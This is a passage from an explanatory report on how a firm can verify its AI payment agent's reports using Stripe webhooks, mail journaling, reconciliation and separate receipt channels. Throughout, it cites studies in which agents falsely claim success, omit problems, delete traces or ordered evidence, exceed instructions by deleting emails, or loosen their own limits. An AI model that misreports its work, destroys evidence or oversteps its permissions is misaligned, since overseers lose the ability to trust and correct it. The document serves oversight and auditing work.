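Suppose the firm pays its suppliers from an account at Stripe. It can register its own endpoint for payment events in place of the agent's, and run a small receiving program there. When an event arrives, the program:

1. checks the tag on the event, using the secret for that endpoint;
2. saves the event exactly as it came, with the tag and the time of arrival;
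3. tells Stripe that the event has arrived;
4. puts a copy in a queue for the agent.

The program should save each event, then acknowledge it to Stripe, then forward it. If it acknowledged the event first and crashed before saving it, Stripe would have no reason to send it again. Stripe tells developers to acknowledge events quickly, before doing anything slow, but saving one event takes very little time. If the program crashes between saving and acknowledging, Stripe sends the event again and the store ends up with two copies, which does no harm because both have the same event ID.

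The program should put a new tag on the forwarded copy, using a different secret, so that the agent never needs the firm's secret. The original tag would often be useless by then. By default, Stripe's software rejects an event if its timestamp is more than five minutes old, so it would reject one that the firm had held until the agent filed its report.

Instead of forwarding events, the firm can register its own endpoint alongside the agent's. Stripe accepts up to 16 event destinations, and each endpoint has its own secret. The agent might see an event slightly before the firm does, but that doesn't matter if the agent can't reach the firm's copy. However, nobody may notice if the firm's endpoint breaks, whereas with forwarding the agent's work would stop too and someone would probably investigate.

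Stripe's *Send events to Amazon EventBridge* describes a version that needs less programming. Stripe delivers events to the firm's own Amazon cloud account, where the firm's rules can send one copy to a searchable log and another to a queue. If the firm doesn't finish connecting the two services within seven days, Amazon deletes the pending connection and Stripe turns off the destination. No events arrive until the setup is complete, so a careless firm could wrongly believe it was storing them.

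The firm can check its store against Stripe's list of events, which goes back up to 30 days. It can also request only the events that Stripe hasn't delivered to every endpoint. Each request returns ten events by default and at most 100, so the program has to keep requesting pages until none are left.

### Keys that can pay but can't redirect receipts

None of this works if the agent can change the endpoint. For events, Stripe's *API permissions reference* lists only read requests. Creating, changing, disabling or deleting an endpoint requires a separate permission, `webhook_write`.

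The firm can therefore give the agent a restricted key that can make payments and perhaps read events, but has no webhook permissions. With this key, the agent can pay a supplier but can't turn off the notice of the payment. Stripe particularly recommends restricted keys for AI agents, and a new key has no permissions until someone adds them.

These limits apply to the key, not the account, so an agent that can log in to the firm's Stripe account through a browser can still change the endpoint there. Stripe asks for a second verification step before it creates a new key, but this protects the firm only if the agent can't receive the code.

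### What an outside record caught

Dai and colleagues measured how much a second writer helps. They tested agents' logs rather than commercial receipts, so their figures show what a second record can do but don't estimate how many supplier receipts a firm would catch.

An initial audit of sixteen frameworks for running agents found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept a log that the framework wrote. A language model did the audit and had to quote the code behind each verdict. A model from another vendor reached the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that passed.

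In the main experiment, five agent programs worked on fourteen coding tasks. A separate process kept an outside record, the *ledger*, of everything that passed between each program and the language model, every process started and every file changed. The researchers then copied the programs' own logs and removed, rewrote or invented one entry in each copy.

The logs alone gave little protection. The hash chain check passed all 28 falsified logs. The best of the language models tested flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the untouched ones, so its higher detection rate came mostly from flagging more logs overall.

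Comparing the logs with the ledger worked far better. A simple program looked for entries in the ledger that were missing from the log, and for entries in the log that were missing from the ledger. In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs took place. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. (It did report missing entries in 15 of the 84, but the agent software really had left those out.)

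In an earlier test, the program found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 originals, using only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and adding further exceptions left only one. A firm that starts comparing reports with receipts should probably expect many false alarms too, until it learns which mismatches are normal.

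The firm should also let a program make the comparison. When Dai and colleagues gave the language models the ledger along with the log, the models were no better at working out what had gone wrong in a run. They didn't test whether the ledger would help the models spot alterations.

A firm's store of receipts would probably catch a smaller share than the ledger did, because suppliers can send receipts to any address they are given. In the ledger's strictest test, each agent program ran in a closed network whose only way out was through the recorder, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

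### Three payments in the report, four in the store

Comparing two records in both directions is called *reconciliation*. At the end of September, the firm's agent reports three payments, but the store holds four receipts.

| Date | Agent's report | Stored receipts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | €1,200 | €1,200 |
| 11 September | €800 | €800 |
| 18 September | €500 | €500 |
| 24 September | none | €1,200 |
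| Total | €2,500 | €3,700 |

The firm's program should match each reported payment to one receipt, and use each entry only once. Otherwise, it could match both 1,200-euro receipts to the payment of 4 September and find nothing wrong. Dai and colleagues found the same weakness when they gave a language model their rules and asked it to add false entries to logs without being caught. The model failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text. In 35 other attempts it reused a genuine sentence from the log, and their program accepted every one. The researchers then changed one line so that each ledger entry could support only one log entry, and the model failed in all 50 attempts in the next round.

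In the firm's case, one receipt is left over. It shows that the report and the store disagree, but this could have several innocent explanations, and the firm can test most of them with a single field.

| Possible explanation | Field to check | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe sent two notices of one payment | Event ID and payment ID | Both notices have the same payment ID and event type |
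| Someone else used the account | ID of the request that caused the payment | The request came from another key, or there was no request |
| The agent paid one invoice twice by mistake | Invoice number | Both payments are for the same invoice |
| The receipt is for a refund | Event type | The event records money coming back |
| The notice arrived late | Time of creation | The payment was made in August |

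*Duplicate notices* are easy to rule out. If Stripe delivers the same event twice, both copies have the same event ID. Stripe also warns that it sometimes creates two separate events for the same thing. These have different event IDs, so the firm should also compare the payment ID and event type.

For a *shared account*, the firm needs to know who asked for the payment. According to Stripe's *Class*, a reference page for one of its programming libraries, each event can include the ID of the request that caused it. If there is no request ID, the payment was automatic, such as a subscription renewal. The firm can look up any request ID in Stripe's logs, which it can view separately for each key. This works only if the agent has its own key, because the firm can't use the logs to distinguish the agent's requests from the bookkeeper's if their software shares a key.

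In a *duplicate payment*, unlike a duplicate notice, the money has gone out twice. The invoice number would show this if the agent's software attached it to the payment. The event may also include an *idempotency key*, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. If the two payments have different keys, the agent's software presented them as separate requests, which could be a programming error or a deliberate second payment. The payments were 20 days apart, so a connection timeout is an unlikely cause, but the agent may have received a reminder and forgotten that it had already paid.

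A refund would change the totals as well as the count. If the supplier had returned the 1,200 euros, the firm would have spent 1,300 euros overall instead of 3,700. The agent's report of three payments would be correct, though it should have mentioned the refund.

*Delay* matters mostly around the end of the month. Stripe retries failed deliveries, so the notice of a payment made on 31 August might arrive on 2 September. The firm should sort receipts by when Stripe created them, not when they arrived. It should also check when the agent wrote its report, since a report finished on 23 September couldn't include a payment made on the 24th. Time zones can also cause a mismatch, because a payment made in Berlin at half past midnight on 1 October is dated 30 September in UTC, which many computer systems use.

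Suppose the leftover receipt has its own payment ID, records a payment made on 24 September, and traces back to a request made with the agent's key to pay an invoice already paid on 4 September. The firm then knows its agent paid the invoice twice, and it can ask the supplier for a refund. It doesn't yet know whether the agent hid the second payment or was unaware of it.

If the forwarding queue shows that the agent's software collected the receipt on 24 September, and the agent left the payment out of a report written on the 30th, ignorance is a weaker excuse. The firm should still check whether the software passed the receipt to the language model, since a fault could have prevented that.

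Emailed receipts are harder to reconcile. A journal report includes the message ID, which identifies duplicates, and the recipients, which may show whose purchase it was. The invoice number and payment date are there only if the supplier included them in the email, and a program has to find them in whatever layout the supplier uses.

### When the operator controls the store

The main objection to this approach is that it protects the firm against the agent but not against whoever runs the store. Akidau and colleagues acknowledge that their own system assumes the platform and its administrators are trustworthy. If the firm uses another company's agent and that company also runs the webhook receiver, the company could remove the fourth receipt from both the agent's mailbox and the store.

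An operator might not even have to delete a report to keep a receipt out of the archive. Microsoft's *Manage journal rules* explains that an administrator can switch a journal rule off, and that Exchange doesn't journal the affected messages while it is off. An operator could switch the rule off for ten minutes around a payment and then switch it on again. Every report in the archive would be genuine, but the report for that payment's receipt would be missing.

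Missing receipts do far more damage when the operator chooses which ones go missing than when they are lost by accident. If the store loses 1% of receipts at random, finding no fourth receipt is still almost as reassuring as it would be with a perfect store. But the firm learns nothing from finding none if the operator would remove any receipt that exposed a hidden payment.

Dai and colleagues used two safeguards against a dishonest operator. They linked the ledger's entries in a hash chain and had a public service timestamp the latest one. This exposes later changes but not entries the operator left out. They also compared the ledger with the language model provider's own copies, which the operator could not change. All 708 calls from the strictest test matched exactly.

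The firm can do the same with Stripe's event list or its bank's records, as long as it uses its own login, not the operator's. It should also keep the store in its own account. Journaling makes this fairly easy because the archive has to be outside Exchange Online, so the firm can pay for it directly even if another company manages its email.

A firm that runs its own agent has less to fear from the operator because it is the operator. It should still avoid giving one employee control of the agent, the journal rules and the archive. A supplier or tax inspector who doubts the firm's word has no particular reason to trust its archive either. Receipts signed with the supplier's private key are more persuasive in that case, but the shared-secret tags on Stripe's webhooks are not.

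### Receipts that never enter the firm's systems

The store also misses any receipt that goes somewhere else. If the agent opens a free mailbox with another provider and gives a supplier that address, the firm's systems have nothing to copy. They also have nothing to copy when a booking site shows its confirmation only on a web page, or when a fraudster takes the money and sends no receipt. If the report and the store both show three payments, the firm knows only that the report agrees with the receipts that reached the store.

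To cover these cases, the firm can record what the agent sends as well as what comes back. If all of the agent's traffic must go through a gateway like Redpanda's, the gateway records the request to open the mailbox or make the booking, whether or not a receipt follows. This is practical when the agent runs on the firm's own computers and uses a short list of services. It is much harder when the agent browses the web freely, because the gateway has to read encrypted traffic and interpret thousands of page visits. It may be impossible when another company hosts the agent.

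A request also doesn't prove that the requested action happened. Dai and colleagues changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before it reached either the language model or the log, so the recorded conversation with the model contained the false result. Only the record of the test process itself revealed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs where the test had failed. Similarly, the gateway might show that the agent asked for a payment, but the firm would need the bank's record to know whether the money left the account.

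## How often AI agents misreport or remove evidence of what they did

People who hold the four views disagree about how often an agent will tamper with evidence of its actions. Those who think it almost never happens will let the agent keep its receipts for convenience, while those who think it is common will want signatures, a separate address or an outside copy. Even a low rate matters. Using the invented numbers from earlier, if an agent forges receipts for only 1% of its false claims, a receipt-backed claim is about eleven times as likely to be false as it would be without forgery.

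Suppose the firm's agent reports three payments for September but made four. There are at least four possible causes.

| Cause | What the agent did | What happened to the fourth receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken report | Misread an error message and thought the payment had failed | Still in the inbox |
| Careless clean-up | Tidied the inbox, then wrote its report from the receipts that were left | Deleted along with harmless messages |
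| Manipulation by an outsider | Followed a fraudster's emailed instructions to pay him and delete the confirmation | Deleted because the fraudster wanted it gone |
| Deliberate concealment | Noticed the duplicate payment and hid it from the firm | Deleted because it exposed the agent |

The right remedy depends on the cause. If the report is mistaken, the firm can find the omitted receipt by opening the inbox. A careless clean-up destroys receipts regardless of what they show. An outsider or a dishonest agent removes the very receipt the firm needs, and the firm can then find it only in a record outside the agent's reach. Most available measurements cover mistaken reports, and they come from coding and simulated customer service, not from paying invoices.

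### Claims of success after a failure

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of agent runs for testing safety monitors, gives a simple example of a mistaken report, in which an email tool returns an error and the agent tells the user the email went out. The researchers made most of the faulty runs by inserting errors into sound ones, so the example doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

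Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a test in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. If an agent says it has refunded 686 dollars, a program can check the test's database for the refund. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these (36%), the agent's last message claimed that it had completed an action. In another 753, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish, asked how to proceed or passed the customer to a person. The other 361 were unclear.

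The 36% is the share of failed runs that ended with a claim of success, but a firm reading its agent's reports would rather know how many of the claims of success are false. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false, and 11 or 12% of the claims made to airline and shop customers. The firm's starting belief of 0.9 in the earlier calculation therefore looks reasonable for this kind of work. Advani tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and newer ones may do better or worse.

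The count of 616 may be somewhat high because Advani's program labelled each failed run by the wording of the agent's last message. In a few of those runs, the refund may have gone through and some other part of the task failed. Human labels matched the program's in 91.5% of 200 labelled failures checked by hand.

False claims made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the phone company tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This is encouraging for the idea of sending receipts to the principal, but it doesn't show that the check made the agents more careful. The customer may have told the agent that the phone still didn't work before the agent closed the case. The phone tasks also differed from the others in many ways, and Advani wants to see more settings where the customer can check the result before attributing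 the difference to the check.

The share of failures with a false claim of success also varied by model, from 13% for the best to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. According to Advani, its reasoning tended to justify the claim of success instead of testing it. The agents in tau2-bench could see the results of their actions and still falsely claimed success, which weakens the argument that agents can be left to read their own receipts because they will notice when a payment fails. A firm that relies on its agent to read receipts should therefore test whether the agent corrects its reports when a receipt contradicts them.

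Advani found a much higher rate on AppWorld, a test with everyday apps for email, payments and shopping. Agents in this test record success or failure in a database field, so the labels don't depend on anybody's wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded an outcome, it recorded success in 1,425, or 76%. The runs used GPT-4o and other models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about the agents a firm would use today.

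### Errors in real work reports

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between software developers and their coding agents. They compared the claims in 435 reports, each from a different randomly chosen session, with the record of what the agent had done. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support.

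The figure is a share of reports, so a long report with one wrong number counts as much as a short one that is wrong throughout. Of the 162 reports, 62 had a single faulty claim and 57 had three or more. All the developers had chosen to share their logs and worked on public projects, so the figure may not hold for private companies.

Many of these errors came with real evidence. One agent reported that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy", but the health check that had succeeded was for the previous version. Another merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully and reported "Done", although it had sent the work to the wrong place. A firm would have the same problem if its agent attached August's receipt to a claim about September's invoice.

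To see what kinds of errors agents make, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 235 (69%), the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 13 (about 4%) were wrong about which actions the agent had taken or when. If this pattern carries over to payments, an agent is more likely to say a debt is settled while the bank is still processing the transfer than to report a transfer it never made.

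The 339 claims include only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so the firm shouldn't conclude from them that agents rarely hide what they do. If an agent made a fourth payment and nobody found out, the case would not be in the set.

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI and used a language model to find those in which an agent mishandled a task. The model identified 6,623 such problems in 4,367 posts. In 679 of these, or 10.3%, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user, for example, discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after claiming to have updated it.

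The 10.3% is a share of reported problems. The same 679 problems would be about 0.4% of all the posts collected. Neither figure shows how often agents misreport their actions, because nobody knows how many tasks the posters' agents carried out without a complaint. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users and found that the number of complaints about a type of problem had practically no relation to how many participants had experienced it. Participants considered the most serious problems the hardest to notice, and they rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice. Complaints are therefore useful for identifying what can go wrong, but they are a poor measure of how often it happens.

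### Having another model check the report

A firm might have a second language model check its agents' reports. Advani tested this with five models, which read complete runs and judged whether the agent had finished the task. He scored them by how often they rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to believe agents that sounded confident at the end. A much simpler program, trained on the words in earlier runs, scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

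GPT-6 Astra caught more unfaithful claims when it checked one claim at a time. When Yang, He and colleagues gave it the reports and the records of the work and asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. They then used the same model to build a checker that lists each claim in a report, looks for evidence in the record and gives a reason for its verdict. The checker caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers designed the checker and also supplied the answers used to score it, so it might score lower in an independent test.

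Any such check depends on which records the checker can read. A second model that reads only the agent's report and inbox could easily miss a deleted receipt. Similarly, Dai and colleagues' models did poorly when they had only the agents' own logs.

### When an outsider's code runs and the trace disappears

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both what agents left out of their reports and what they did to the traces. The agents were given a small data-processing task in a folder that also contained a planted Python file. The file had the same name as a module, which is ready-made code that Python programs load when they need it, so a program started in that folder could load the planted file by mistake. If it did, the planted file created a marker file and passed the request to the genuine module, and the agent's task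 continued as usual.

The marker did no harm, but an attacker could have put harmful code in the same place. The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3. They ran each model three times with a module that agents usually load by name and three times with one that other library code loads in the background. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file created, changed, renamed or deleted.

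The planted code ran in 62 of the 90 trials. Only 13 of the 62 final reports (21%) mentioned the security problem. Three of those 13 denied that the code had run, although the monitor had recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times. The agent in the 19-run case used GLM-5.3.

In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent wrote at some point that the file had a side effect, looked suspicious or posed some other risk. At least 33 agents therefore noticed a problem and left it out of the final report. They may have thought it irrelevant, because the prompt was a single sentence about processing data. A firm can reduce this kind of omission with a reporting form that requires the agent to list failed payments, repeated requests and anything else it didn't expect, even if it considers the matter closed.

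By the end of 10 of the 62 trials (16%), the agent had deleted the marker (six trials) or overwritten it (four). Anyone who looked only at the folder could have concluded that the code never ran, but the outside monitor had the full history. An agent using GPT-5.6 Luna deleted the marker in one trial and saved a summary of its task over it in another.

The second of these doesn't look like a cover-up, since the agent apparently just needed somewhere to put its summary. Deleting a stray file could also be a sensible repair. The researchers didn't measure intent, so the 16% is the rate at which traces were lost, whether or not the agent meant to hide them. The task didn't tell the agents to preserve the marker either, but an agent that handles invoices can easily be told to keep receipts.

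An attacker benefits from an agent's silence almost regardless of the reason for it. In these trials, the attacker planted one file and gave the agent no instructions, and in 49 of the 62 trials the agent did not mention the problem. A fraudster who gets an agent to pay a false invoice might also benefit from its silence if the agent treats the payment as routine. The trials did not measure how often an outsider could persuade an agent to delete a receipt, which would require the agent to follow a suspicious instruction.

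The trials were also limited because all the agents ran on the same simple software, without network access, and some may have guessed they were in a test. Each model had only six runs, too few to rank the models. GPT-6 Astra was the only one that never ran the planted code, mostly because it started its programs outside the folder, but six runs are weak evidence that it would always avoid running the code.

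A firm can look for careless clean-up in its own records. Suppose an agent reports 100 payments and deletes one receipt in ten, regardless of what the receipt says. About ten of the reported payments will then have no receipt in the inbox. An agent that deletes only the receipts for payments it wants to hide will leave all 100 in place. Missing receipts for reported payments are therefore more likely to come from tidying, a bad filter or poor delivery than from concealment. A complete set rules out careless clean-up but not concealment, because a dishonest agent would also keep the receipts for the payments it reported.

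### The emails that Summer Yue's agent deleted

An AI agent can remove hundreds of emails from an inbox before its owner stops it, as happened to Summer Yue, who directs AI safety research at Meta. Fortune (2026) dates the incident to February. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue asked OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It moved hundreds of them to the trash or the archive without asking. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

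She then asked whether it remembered her instruction. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," apologised and said that it had saved a new rule to ask for approval first. Yue, however, said that the instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation and lost the instruction.

If Yue is right, the agent's confession was partly wrong. It may have said it remembered the instruction only because she had just repeated it in her question. An agent's admission tells the owner where to look, but the owner should still check it against the mailbox.

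The case shows that an agent can delete a lot of evidence quickly. It doesn't show concealment, since the agent deleted the emails while Yue was watching and admitted it when she asked. Any receipts among those emails would have disappeared from the inbox too, although she could probably have recovered most of them from the trash or the archive. The case also shows that telling an agent not to delete is weaker than removing its permission to delete, because a long conversation can push the instruction out of the agent's view without changing the permissions on its key.

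Giving an agent access to an inbox is also risky because some of the messages there give people authority. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents with access to their owner's inbox sometimes used messages meant for the owner to loosen their own limits. Circle, whose wallet service the researchers tested, has since added a warning to its documentation never to give an AI agent unrestricted access to the owner's email account. If the firm relies partly on a spending limit to prevent a fourth payment, it should keep messages that can change that limit away from the agent as carefully as it does the receipts.

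### Deleting evidence on orders

Some agents will knowingly destroy evidence if the person in charge tells them to. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor staff messages at a fictional company. The messages show that an employee found evidence of fraud, went to confront the chief executive and was hurt. The chief executive then tells the agent to delete everything the employee wrote that day.

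Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model, and the agents deleted the messages in 105 of the 160 runs. In 85 of those runs, the agent discussed the evidence of wrongdoing and deleted it anyway. Seven models deleted the messages every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Gemini 3 Pro deleted the messages nine times out of ten.

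The agents had instructions to obey the chief executive, protect the company's profits and delete messages that could make it liable, so the 105 runs don't show how often agents would delete evidence without an order. The agents also weren't hiding anything they had done themselves, and some may have recognised the scenario as a test.

The study is more relevant when the operator is dishonest. Suppose the firm uses another company's agent, and that company tells the agent to delete any receipt that shows an overcharge. Many of the models in the study might obey. Choosing a model with a good record would help, but ten runs without a deletion rule out only deletion rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. This is another reason for the firm to keep its receipts in its own account.

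### What a test of receipts would have to measure

None of the results above establishes that agents delete receipts on their own initiative to hide their mistakes, which would be more worrying. The three false denials about the planted code come closest, but the code often ran in the background, so those agents may have believed what they wrote. A brief search found no study that measures how often agents delete or fabricate receipts from a counterparty.

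Such a study could use the methods of the module-shadowing trials. Researchers would give an agent a mailbox and a set of invoices, and arrange for some payments to go wrong in ways that reflect badly on the agent. An outside system would keep a copy of every receipt. After the agent wrote its report, the researchers would compare the report, the mailbox and the outside copies.

To measure deletion, researchers would need to include routine receipts as well as embarrassing ones. An agent that deleted 5% of both would probably just be tidying up, but one that deleted 5% of the routine receipts and 40% of the embarrassing ones would be choosing which evidence to remove. To measure forgery, researchers would also have to create cases in which a payment had failed and the agent had a reason to claim that it had succeeded.

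The study would have to be large. If an agent deletes 1% of embarrassing receipts, researchers need about 300 such receipts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. They would also have to repeat the test for each model, because models behaved very differently in the other studies.

A firm could run a smaller version with its own agent in a test account before letting it pay real invoices. If the agent left all 30 embarrassing receipts untouched, the firm could be 95% confident that it deletes such receipts no more than about 10% of the time, assuming it behaves the same way with real money.

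## Whether a separate channel stays separate, and whether anyone reads it

A firm that can't be sure its agent will leave receipts alone can have suppliers send them to a separate mailbox or phone. This protects the firm only if suppliers have the firm's real address, the agent can't get into either one, and somebody at the firm acts on what arrives.

### Whose address the supplier has

Suppose the agent finds a cheaper stationery supplier and opens an account there, giving its own address as the contact. It may not intend to be dishonest, since if it gave the firm's accounts inbox, it would have to wait for a bookkeeper to click the confirmation link. In Singh's newsletter example, an agent avoided that wait by using a mailbox it had just created.

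A confirmation link shows only that whoever filled in the form can read mail at that address. When an agent fills in the form, passing the check means the agent can read the receipts sent there. The supplier is unlikely to notice that the mailbox belongs to an agent, since Nylas describes its agent mailboxes as "indistinguishable from a human-operated account" to anyone who deals with them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has rules for a similar problem, in which a thief who takes over an account might also receive the warnings about it. They appear in SP 800-63B-4, the volume of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) that covers people logging in to government systems. A provider must support at least two notification addresses for each account. If it has checked the customer's identity, it must have validated at least one of those addresses during the check.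 It must send notices to every address on file, apart from most postal ones. When someone adds a new way to log in, the notice must be sent independently of that transaction.

A supplier could send receipts to both the agent's address and the firm's. NIST recommends letting customers update their own notification addresses, but the supplier would have to prevent the agent's login from doing so.

The supplier still needs to get the firm's address from someone other than the agent. It could do so in four steps:

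1. The agent gives the firm's legal name and the address it proposes for receipts.
2. The supplier looks up the firm's contact details in a company register, an existing contract or another source that the agent can't edit.
3. The supplier sends a code to those contact details, with a note that an agent has opened an account and proposed this address for receipts.
4. Someone at the firm enters the code on the supplier's website, or tells the supplier that the address is wrong.

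The second step matters most. Peregrine's regulator skipped it by taking the bank's address from a forged letter. The supplier could let the agent place small orders, such as a box of paper, while it waits for the code, so that a slow bookkeeper doesn't delay them.

Most suppliers have little reason to go to this trouble. If a letter with a code costs 2 euros and the supplier earns 10% on its sales, the letter uses up the whole profit on a 20-euro order, though it would hardly matter on a 1,200-euro order. The supplier may also lose customers who don't want to wait. It will have fewer arguments over orders that nobody at the firm recognises, but most of the benefit goes to the firm.

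The firm should therefore expect to do most of the work. Setting up an account with each regular supplier and adding the agent as a user with limited rights would be a one-time job, taking five hours for thirty suppliers at ten minutes each. A bank or shopping platform could do it with less effort, because it could verify the firm's address once and pass it to every supplier. For a shop that the agent uses only once, neither the firm nor the shop is likely to set this up, and the firm will have to rely on its bank records.

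### When the agent can reach the other channel too

Suppose every supplier sends its receipts to the firm's accounts inbox, and the firm later connects that inbox to the agent so that the agent can answer suppliers' questions. Nylas' *Share your email with your agent* explains how to give an agent full read and write access to an inbox its owner already uses. With that access, the agent can delete the receipts, even though the suppliers still send them to the same address.

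Channels can also merge without anyone deciding to connect them. An agent that works in the owner's browser can open any site where the owner is still logged in, which may include their webmail and bank accounts. If the owner's phone copies text messages to a laptop, an agent on the laptop may be able to read them.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* treats a login code as out-of-band if it arrives over a different channel from the one the person is using to log in. Both channels may end on the same device, provided the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without the person's participation. By this test, a phone can hold both the agent's app and the bank's app, but the channels are no longer separate if the agent can read the phone's screen or notifications. The same is true if the owner turned on message copying a year ago and forgot about it, because the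 owner is hardly participating when each message leaks.

NIST wrote this test for logins, where the danger is that someone else reads a secret code. With receipts, the greater danger is that someone deletes them or stops them from arriving. An agent with read-only access to the accounts inbox fails NIST's test, yet it can't withhold a receipt from the firm, though it can tailor its own report to match the receipts it reads. A bank alert sent to a phone that the agent can't read passes the test, but it's of little use if the agent can switch alerts off on the bank's website.

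A person whose login code doesn't arrive can't log in and knows that something is wrong, but a purchase goes ahead even if its receipt never arrives. The firm may also need that receipt a year later, whereas a login attempt expires within ten minutes.

The firm shouldn't apply NIST's rules to receipts word for word. NIST bans email for out-of-band login because it considers email too vulnerable. But it exempts codes that confirm an address, and it lets account notices go anywhere the provider can reliably reach the customer. An emailed receipt is still good evidence if it has a valid signature and is in a mailbox the agent can't open.

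NIST allows text messages and phone calls for login with restrictions, and tells providers to watch for warning signs such as a recent SIM card change or a number moved to another phone company. NIST's *Change Log* says the current version also drops an earlier ban on internet phone numbers. A firm should be more careful with internet numbers, because the owner, or an agent using the owner's browser, can often read their messages on a website.

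| Channel | Access that would join it to the agent's | Setting that keeps them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Second mailbox | A browser where the mailbox is open; a mail connection that covers both mailboxes; control of the address that receives password resets | A login that nobody uses in the agent's browser; no shared connection; a recovery address that the agent can't read |
| Text message | Messages copied to the agent's computer; a login to the phone company's website | Copying switched off; a phone that the agent doesn't use; a PIN for any change of SIM card |
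| Banking app | Control of the phone's screen; a bank login that can edit alerts | No screen access for the agent; a separate bank user for the agent, without rights over alerts or contact details |
| Paper statement | A bank login that can change the postal address or switch to electronic statements; scans in a shared folder | A second person's approval for those changes; a bookkeeper who reads the paper original |
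| Hardware device with its own screen | Companion software on the agent's computer that can change what the device trusts or displays | Settings that someone can change only on the device; a person who reads the device's screen, not the computer's |

Password resets are easy to overlook. If the firm creates a second mailbox with a strong password but uses the main inbox as its recovery address, an agent that can read the main inbox can reset the password through the emailed link and get in. To find such routes, the firm can list every account the agent can open, add every account those accounts could reset, and repeat until the list stops growing. Any receipt channel on the final list isn't separate. Circle's warning about giving agents unrestricted access to email concerned spending limits, but it applies equally to receipts.

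The firm can also test the separation by sending a harmless message containing a made-up order number to the separate channel, then asking the agent to find that number with the tools it already has. If the agent quotes the number, the channels have merged. If it doesn't, it may have looked in the wrong place, so the test can't replace the list. The firm should repeat both whenever it gives the agent a new tool or connects a new account.

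### Whether people act on alerts

Markert, Lassak and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications*, tested what people do when they get an unexpected security notice. They told volunteers that the study was about mentally rotating shapes, and had them create an account. A week later, 119 of the volunteers received an email about a login they hadn't made. The right response was to change the password, as the email told them, but only 26 of the 119 (22%) did so within the two days allowed. Another 110 volunteers received the same kind of email after they had logged in, and none changed the password.

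Of all 229 volunteers, 181 remembered the email, and a hidden tracking image showed that 26 of the others had opened it. In the group with the false login, 94 of the 119 understood that the email was about a new login. Of those who did nothing, 15 said they had reacted without much thought, 14 said they found the email itself suspicious, and 11 said, incorrectly, that they had logged in themselves.

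The account had almost no value to its owners, and Markert and colleagues expect that more people would act to protect an important one. Still, the result suggests that the number of messages people open is a poor measure of how well a channel works. A bookkeeper could open a receipt for 1,200 euros, assume that a colleague had approved the purchase, and do nothing.

*Sending out an SMS* (Grubb, Nieboer and colleagues, 2025) summarises much larger trials, run in 2017 and 2018 with 1.1 million customers of two large UK banks. The banks enrolled randomly chosen customers in text alerts for when they had gone into overdraft or a payment was about to fail. Customers could still avoid the fee by putting money into the account the same day. The alerts reduced fees for unarranged overdrafts and failed payments by 17 to 19%, and fees for overdrafts agreed in advance by 4 to 8%.

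The alerts therefore changed what people did, but they prevented less than half of the avoidable overdrafts. Most of the savings came from customers who moved money they already had, which takes a minute or two. Some customers also received an earlier warning, when their balance fell below 50 or 100 pounds. The earlier warning added no statistically significant savings, although in the full paper Grubb, Kelly and colleagues (2024) don't rule out a worthwhile effect.

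The timing of a message seems to matter a lot. An earlier study by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used data from two large banks and found that annual summaries of fees had no effect on overdraft charges, balances or switching between banks. Customers who signed up for text alerts or a banking app paid 5 to 8% less in unarranged overdraft charges, and those who signed up for both paid 24% less. These customers had chosen to sign up, so the randomised trials are better evidence of what alerts do for everyone else. When UK banks had to offer alerts from 2012, fewer than 10% of customers enrolled, and at some banks only 1% did. A firm should therefore ask its bank to switch on alerts for every account its agent uses, rather than leave this to each employee.

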